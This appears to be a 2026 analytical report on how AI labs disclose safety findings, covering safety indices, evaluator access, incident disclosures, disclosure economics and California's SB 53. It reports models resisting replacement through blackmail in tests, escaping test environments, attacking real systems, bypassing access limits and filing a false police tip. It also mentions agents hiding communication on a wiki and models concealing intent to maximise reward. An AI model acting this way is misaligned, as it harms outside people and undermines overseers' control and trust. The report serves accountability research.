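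The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers safety more directly. Experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The top grade has barely changed since the first edition, when it was a C, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It was already a C+ in December 2025. Companies further down have moved more. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped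 earlier promises to pause.

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, report their limitations and protect their weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI got 83%, the average was a little over 50%, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their weights.

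A zero there means only that the researchers found no public account of how the company protects its weights. The company may protect them but keep quiet to avoid helping thieves. Any index that relies on published documents has this weakness, and it can also reward labs for how much they report rather than how thoroughly they test. If an index gives a point for each risk that a lab reports having tested for, a lab that spends a day on each of ten risks gets ten points, while a lab that spends a month on each of three gets three.

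The Safety Index reduces this problem by having experts judge quality, but they still rely largely on what companies publish or tell them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. The nine companies average 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for "existential safety" (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. This gap suggests that writing documents is easier than solving the underlying problems. Low scores for openness are therefore more informative than high ones, since a long report may hide poor work, but outsiders cannot check work that a lab does not describe at all.

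### Do incentives explain the scores?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that incentives affect how much labs disclose. The big companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranked in the middle, and the researchers propose that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Yet *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a Stanford HAI article on the same results, attributes the differences mainly to how much priority each company chooses to give transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

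The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because companies in the same industry face different incentives. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four developers that sell only to businesses were much more open than the rest, and scored about five times as many points on average for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Business customers may demand this information because they worry about copyright claims. But IBM, one of the four, does not make frontier models, so it also has fewer secrets that a rival would want. Four companies are too few to tell how much each factor contributes.

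### Late and missing system cards

In spring and summer 2025, three leading companies released models without the safety documents that outsiders expected.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card, its version of a system card. It said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

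OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on 14 April and said it would not write a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It did write one for its stronger reasoning models. Prioritizing stronger models is reasonable if a weaker one adds no new dangers, but OpenAI alone decided that GPT-4.1 added none. A month later, it published some test results for GPT-4.1 on a new website.

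xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, calling it the world's most intelligent model, so it could hardly have used OpenAI's excuse. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It gave little explanation. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay in public, which is a kind of pressure that rivals can apply without taking a single customer.

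In all three cases, companies launched on time and did the paperwork later or not at all. This is consistent with a race but does not prove one, because a small safety team could miss a deadline for other reasons, and none of the companies has published records of how it chose its launch dates.

By late 2026 the leading labs were often franker in their documents, and the cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra included unflattering results. But improvement was uneven. In the July Safety Index, six of the nine companies got a D+ or lower for sharing information, and when Google released Deep Think in February, outsiders again could not see the tests it said it had run. The new laws may also account for some of the leaders' improvement, so it is poor evidence of what labs would do voluntarily.

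### What stays inside

System cards describe finished models, but labs also do safety research that never appears in them, and staff have complained about obstacles to publishing it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the lab did not block papers about security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

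Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly so that he could publish more freely. He wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He also considered some limits on publishing reasonable. His account suggests that bureaucracy and concern about reputation restricted him more than any plan to bury particular findings.

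OpenAI restrained departing staff more directly. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, and had threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. For many employees those shares were worth more than everything else they owned. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release former staff from them. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and the company said it had never carried it out. The threat could still have deterred former employees from giving warnings, and nobody can count the warnings they withheld. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and released the people who had signed them.

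Incidents can also stay hidden for a while. In September 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months.

### Commercial reasons and innocent ones

A lab may withhold a finding because it would frighten customers or help a rival, but there are also innocent reasons. Its safety staff may not have had time to write it up. The details might help someone build a weapon or break into a system. Published test questions can end up in the data that the lab and others use to train later models, which may then do well by remembering the answers.

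These reasons affect disclosure in different ways. A shortage of time should delay good and bad results alike. Concern about weapons should lead a lab to withhold its methods but still publish its conclusions. A lab worried about contaminated training data would keep its test questions private but could still publish the scores. None of these reasons explains the preference the DeepMind researchers described for withholding results that compare badly with a rival's.

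When information affects competition between labs, it is harder to tell whether a lab withholds it for commercial or safety reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A method that makes AI research faster could belong in either group. Publishing it would reduce Anthropic's lead and might also speed up a race that Anthropic considers dangerous, so outsiders can't tell from the company's silence alone which concern mattered.

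A lab can partly solve this problem by showing its private evidence to someone it trusts to keep it confidential. That person can then tell the public whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusions.

### METR's review of the misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best-documented attempt at voluntary disclosure. According to the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

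Anthropic supported that rating with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist without the company's knowledge, and that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser misalignment. It also included Claude's review of the argument, but a model's opinion can't establish whether that model is trustworthy.

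Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

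The reason for a low rating determines how long it will last. In a simple model, the risk is

*m* · *k* · *u*,

where *m* is the probability that a model is seriously misaligned, *k* is the probability that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and *u* is the probability that the safeguards then fail to stop it. Suppose that one person thinks *m* is 2%, *k* is 20% and *u* is 10%, while another thinks they are 20%, 0.4% and 50%. Both get a risk of 0.04%. If a more capable successor raises *k* to 100%, the first person's estimate rises to 0.2% and the second person's to 10%. These are not Anthropic's or METR's figures, but they show how two parties can agree about this year's model and disagree sharply about next year's.

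Examples that Anthropic included only in the private version of the report also affected the verdict. They led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards, and they learned this only because METR had seen both versions.

The review had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its facts against the company's records. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The veto still weakens the evidence somewhat, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

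METR had found similar faults before. In March, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the sensitivity of its alignment tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

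This record could mean that Anthropic reaches sound conclusions with weak arguments, or that METR hesitates to reject a conclusion. In May, METR specified which outside evidence had changed its mind, which supports the first reading. Neither reading gives much assurance about a future model for which no such evidence exists.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got far more access for its next assessment, a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was based at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test scores and AI use.

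METR estimated that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that serves both safety and profit.

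METR had a right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can then see how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the findings. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which studied AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since rivals would pay close attention to how a leading lab speeds up its research.

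The new access also revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

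The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it left out most of the uncertainty. METR's estimate from test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below two. The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for research automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

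A lab can find problems while preparing evidence for an outsider, before the outsider reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, containing a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have overlooked the fourth case for longer if nobody had asked for the files.

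### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff were now working inside the company as evaluators, with company computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access"), reported that they could use almost the same internal tools as the company's own risk team. The agreement also lets METR publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

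OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of several assessors, who may notice different things. The agreed scope is a drawback if it excludes the worst problem. Delaying publication could also matter, since a warning published a month after launch does little for customers who have already installed the model. Assessors may refuse a request to delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

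Redaction is the main weakness in both labs' disclosures. The November assessment shows that a company can respect an evaluator's right to publish and still remove most of the best evidence. An independent referee with the power to overrule unnecessary redactions would help, but would need access to the redacted information.

Evaluators need good tests as well as good access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who stressed the need for expert evaluators and repeatable tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of redacted data.

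### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes no money from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is not one. METR gets free use of the models, which is worth money, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and part of its funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem and ranks last the objection that Anthropic can send METR away. Dario Amodei compared such evaluators to government bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss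 its supervisors.

Even so, Anthropic's power to dismiss METR is probably the strongest objection. METR's criticisms in October and November, both published after Gyges wrote, suggest that its ties have not kept it quiet. But METR cannot make a lab act on its findings, and it has been open about the limits of its role. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An evaluator that a lab can dismiss is most useful while the lab wants to be believed, and would be most at risk of dismissal just after finding something that threatened a profitable launch.

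Pollution audits in India suggest that the choice of evaluator matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat used to hire and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories audited by randomly assigned firms instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and researchers repeated some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure than whether a model is misaligned.

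A shared testing body could apply some of these lessons to AI. The labs would pay into a common fund, and the body would assign evaluators and use the same tests on everyone, so no lab could choose a lenient reviewer. OpenAI's November proposal for shared safety checks would need such a body to carry them out. METR's pilot with four companies is a small precedent. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR gave each company a private report, and that the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could release but had no editorial control over the public version.

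A body the labs jointly controlled would still have a conflict of interest. No single lab could dismiss an awkward evaluator, but all would benefit from easy tests, and the largest contributors could threaten to leave. The body's independence would depend on who appointed its directors, whether members could withdraw their money after a bad result, and whether it could publish bad results without members' consent.

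## What does publishing bad news cost a lab?

Labs would object less to an independent testing body if its unfavorable findings did them little harm. One line of economic theory implies that hiding bad news is pointless. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, customers assume the worst of a firm that keeps quiet, so every firm except the worst does better by publishing.

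### Why silence can give a firm away

Suppose five labs have run safety tests on their models and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one, and customers pay more for a safer model. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model has the average score, 60, and pay accordingly. The labs that scored 100 and 80 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Customers then know that a silent lab scored 60, 40 or 20, and they pay silent labs for the new average, 40. Now the lab that scored 60 gains by publishing. That cuts the average among silent labs to 30, so the lab that scored 40 publishes too. Only the lab that scored 20 is left, and customers can work out that its score is the lowest.

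The argument holds only if customers care about the result, can verify it and know that the lab has it, and if publishing is free. System cards come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because frontier labs customarily publish one with each major model. When Google and xAI released models without them in 2025, critics noticed, and both companies eventually published something. But outsiders won't notice if a lab leaves out a test they have never heard of.

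### Two reasons firms stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of publishing stops this process early. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that publishing costs a lab as much as losing 10 points would. If every lab below some score *t* keeps quiet, customers value silent labs at the average, *t*/2. A lab that scores exactly *t* is indifferent when

*t* − 10 = *t*/2,

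which gives *t* = 20. A lab with a score of 18 keeps quiet because publishing would leave it with 8, while customers value silent labs at 10. If publishing costs 30 points, all labs below 60 keep quiet, and customers can no longer tell a mediocre lab from a dreadful one.

Publishing a safety finding takes staff time, and it can help attackers and lead to bad headlines. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that a lab may also withhold a safety technique it finds too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab doesn't use it. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company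 publishes most of its work on such risks, but conceded that colleagues might feel more pressure. A prominent Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything.

Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to publish. Suppose only half the labs have tested their models. Some silent labs then have no results to hide, and their models are average on average, so customers cannot assume the worst. If scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing is free, labs that have tested hide any score below about 41. If customers know that 90% of labs have tested, the cut-off falls to about 24.

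This second obstacle applies well to safety testing because labs largely choose their own tests. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test for launches, but a customer who asked for ChatGPT's sycophancy score could not have known whether the company lacked such a test or was hiding a bad score.

Whether a lab that fears bad news should avoid testing depends on whether it can hide the result. In the example where half the labs have tested, customers value a silent lab at 41. A lab that tests can publish a good score and bury a bad one, which is worth about 59 on average, so it gains by testing. If leaks and lawsuits bring out every result, however, customers know that a silent lab has not tested, and they value it at the overall average of 50. Testing also yields 50 on average, so a lab that has to pay for the test is better off without it. A lab therefore has the strongest incentive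 not to test when it expects that it can't keep the result secret. The calculation leaves out the value of finding a fault in time to fix it, which is often the main reason to test. Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, treats it as an open question whether firms do too little or too much testing and reporting when both are costly.

### When a warning helps a rival

In these theories, a firm wants to impress its customers. In Ding's model, a lab that warns of a dangerous ability must consider that a rival may speed up in response. The rival treats the warning as a sign of progress because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. But the warning also lets defenders protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

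Ding describes the situation with a few quantities. The values here are illustrative:

- *q* = 0.6 is the probability that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- *u* = 0.4 is the lowest probability of facing an advanced lab at which the rival gains by speeding up.
- *K*<sub>L</sub> = 1 and *K*<sub>H</sub> = 2 are the losses that a less advanced and an advanced lab suffer if the rival speeds up.
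- *C* = 10 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*.
- *b* is the lab's benefit from warning, such as a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt the lab too, or a public reward.

If the rival speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, a lab expects to lose *K·x* by warning, where *K* is *K*<sub>L</sub> or *K*<sub>H</sub>. It warns whenever preparing the warning costs less than *b* − *K·x*, so the share of findings it publishes is

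*z* = (*b* − *K·x*)/*C*.

Take *b* = 2. If the rival never reacted, both kinds of lab would publish 20% of their findings, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs. That is above 40%, so the rival would want to speed up every time. But if it always did, an advanced lab would gain 2 and lose 2 by warning, and would keep quiet. Warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and the rival would have no reason to hurry. The outcome settles where 40% of warnings come from advanced labs and the rival is indifferent. It speeds up after a fraction *x* = *b*/*b*† of warnings, where

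*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*) · *u* · (*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8.

A government might hope to get more warnings by rewarding labs for them. The table shows the effect of a reward that raises *b* from 2 to 2.4.

| | *b* = 2 | *b* = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that advanced labs publish | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Findings that less advanced labs publish | 12.9% | 15.4% |
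| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 71% | 86% |
| All findings that lead to a warning and a faster rival | 6.1% | 8.8% |

The reward produces 20% more warnings, but also 44% more cases in which a warning makes the rival speed up. An official who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the share from advanced labs would be 40% with or without the reward.

The value of the extra warnings depends on how much they help defenders. In Ding's numerical example, defenders' precautions reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival adds 4, so a warning makes the world safer on average only if the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. With those figures, warnings would do slightly more good than harm at *b* = 2 and more harm than good at *b* = 2.4. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings in the model always reduce risk, because the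 lab would also be harmed by any accident and warns only when the precautions reduce the danger by more than a faster rival would increase it.

Labs could also warn defenders confidentially. Suppose a public warning is worth 2 to the lab and a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders, is worth 1.8. The rival then speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. Advanced labs report 18% of their findings, about half of those publicly, and less advanced labs publish 19%. Both figures are much higher than in the table because the labs with the most to lose can warn defenders without alerting their rival.

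The model assumes one warning and one reaction, whereas real labs deal with each other for years. It doesn't let the lab choose whether to run the test, and it leaves out reporters, regulators and customers who might leave. The warning in the model also reveals nothing directly about the AI system's abilities, but Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview came with test results, so a rival hardly needed to infer its progress. Finally, the model covers only dangerous abilities, which are signs of strength, whereas news that a competitor's AI system lies gives a rival little reason to hurry.

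Some evidence suggests that labs react to signs of progress elsewhere. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. After the Mythos warning, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives selected users access to its cybersecurity tools, but it had existed since February and helps defenders. Public evidence does not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

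### Claude and the blackmail headlines

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was its first to include a detailed assessment of a model's alignment. It described a test, set in a fictional company, in which Claude was given information that it was about to be replaced and often tried to blackmail the person responsible. A month later, Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

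Most of the publicity was about Claude. A 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post describes Claude's behaviour at length, then adds that other providers' models behaved similarly. Anthropic's explanation also made the news that year, under the headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

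A paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 received similar coverage. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* said that AI had hidden dangerous intent 70% of the time, though the article explained that the model was experimental.

This supports the complaint that the press punishes candid labs. Google's model did as badly as Claude in the blackmail test, but Anthropic had designed the test, published it and put Claude at the centre of the first report. A lab that had never run such a test would have produced no headline. But publishing the test also let others build on it. Anthropic has since published case studies of related failures, such as agents that alter records or hide a code change, to help developers measure them.

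### Altman's complaint about fear

Rivals can also make a warning less credible. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports what Altman said on the Core Memory podcast after Anthropic's April 2026 warning. If software companies had believed him, they might have fixed their software more slowly. But Neowin also reports that governments and organisations around the world had reacted with alarm.

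Altman was hardly a neutral judge. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and that in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In August 2026, OpenAI issued a similar warning about its own model, Astra. But his remark does point to a real difference between kinds of bad news. A warning about a model's hacking skill also advertises the model, while a report that it sends false information to the police would put customers off.

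### One lab's admission starts another's search

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its own records in response on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found the first three of the break-ins mentioned earlier, and it published them on 30 July.

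In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had successfully contacted by then had not detected the break-ins.

This is one of the clearest cases showing that disclosure can improve safety. Anthropic said it began its search because of OpenAI's report, and the dates are consistent with that. Without the report, the break-ins might have remained unknown for months. The earliest of the three dated from April, and a fourth, found later, dated from January.

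The press covered the two labs' admissions together. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) said the admissions raised new questions about how labs secure their tests. A lab can also use a rival's disclosure to make its own failure look milder. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, but also listed ways its own incidents compared favourably. It noted, for example, that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used a connection left open by mistake.

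Anthropic's account of the incidents became less flattering as the company investigated further. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. In September it called Claude's actions misaligned, after its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real and Mythos 5 had still attacked. By then, Anthropic had promised to publish a transcript and had been arranging for METR to review the evidence. Those plans gave it a reason to correct its account before somebody else did, though its staff might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

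The admissions also led to repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new system that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved teams to security work and did not let them return to their old jobs until they met set criteria. That probably burdened Anthropic more than the headlines did, but the burden came from fixing the problem rather than publishing it.

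Labs don't always control when bad news comes out. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out more than two months later.

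### A false tip about a murder

The review that Anthropic began in July also turned up less serious cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

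The form that attracted the most attention was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in the form, saying it might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found the tip marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator.

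Anthropic had chosen not to name the organisations involved, but the police issued their own statement, calling the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Landymore (2026) covered the story in Futurism under the headline *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Сизов (2026) chose a harsher headline, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), and argued that the late discovery showed how little the lab knew about its models' behaviour in real time.

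The criticism of the delay was fair, and it gives labs a reason to detect such incidents and notify people sooner rather than hide them. But hiding this one would probably have done less damage to Anthropic's reputation. Suppose a lab loses 10 points of reputation by admitting an incident and 50 by being caught hiding it. Hiding it does less damage on average if the chance of being caught is below 20%, and the chance that somebody would have traced a tip in a spam folder to Anthropic was surely lower than that. The decision to publish therefore suggests that Anthropic had motives other than avoiding bad press. Those motives may have been self-interested, since the company was weeks from publishing its prospectus and needed the trust of the agencies whose websites Claude had misused.

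Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic has checked its security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the four kinds of behaviour. The company thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but added that users give Claude ambiguous tasks every day.

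Suspending web access protects outsiders immediately, but it removes the conditions in which these faults appeared. Until Anthropic restores access or builds a realistic simulation of the web, its tests may miss similar faults, so fewer incidents would not prove that Claude had improved.

### Has candour cost customers?

No public evidence shows that a lab lost many customers because it published a safety finding. In 2025, the year of the blackmail headlines, Anthropic reported that its revenue had grown from $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. It raised $13 billion from investors at the end of that period. These figures do not prove that the coverage was harmless, because growth that fast can hide a loss. At a steady rate, a company growing fivefold in eight months makes up a 5% revenue loss in about eight days.

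Share prices are no more informative, because Anthropic was not yet listed when it published its October report. Investors bought its shares eagerly six weeks later, but they were buying the whole business, and one report may have mattered little to them. Anthropic could look for an effect by comparing cancellations and lost contracts in the weeks before and after each disclosure, but it has not published such figures.

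The clearest loss of sales came from the export-control order of June 2026, which officials apparently issued because they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order gives labs reason to worry about how officials will react to the next flaw they report, even though Anthropic did not cause it by publishing a finding. The threat of a shutdown could deter candour more than even a large number of hostile articles would.

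Candour about bad news seems to earn a lab trust mainly among specialists, as in Redwood Research's response to Anthropic's training error. It is much less clear that customers reward it. They would have to treat other labs' silence as a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom predict, and there is little public evidence that they do.

Anthropic kept publishing despite the hostile coverage. After July it released further accounts of its models' misbehaviour in September and twice in October, and described the report that included the false tip as part of an effort to publish such reports more often. Anthropic may be unusually willing to publish them because it markets itself as the careful lab. A company with a different reputation might have concluded from the same headlines that it was safer not to search its records.

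## What do disclosure laws require, and have labs complied?

Some governments now require labs to disclose some bad news. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US law of its kind. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the EU has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

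### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

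A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law would therefore not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate conversations.

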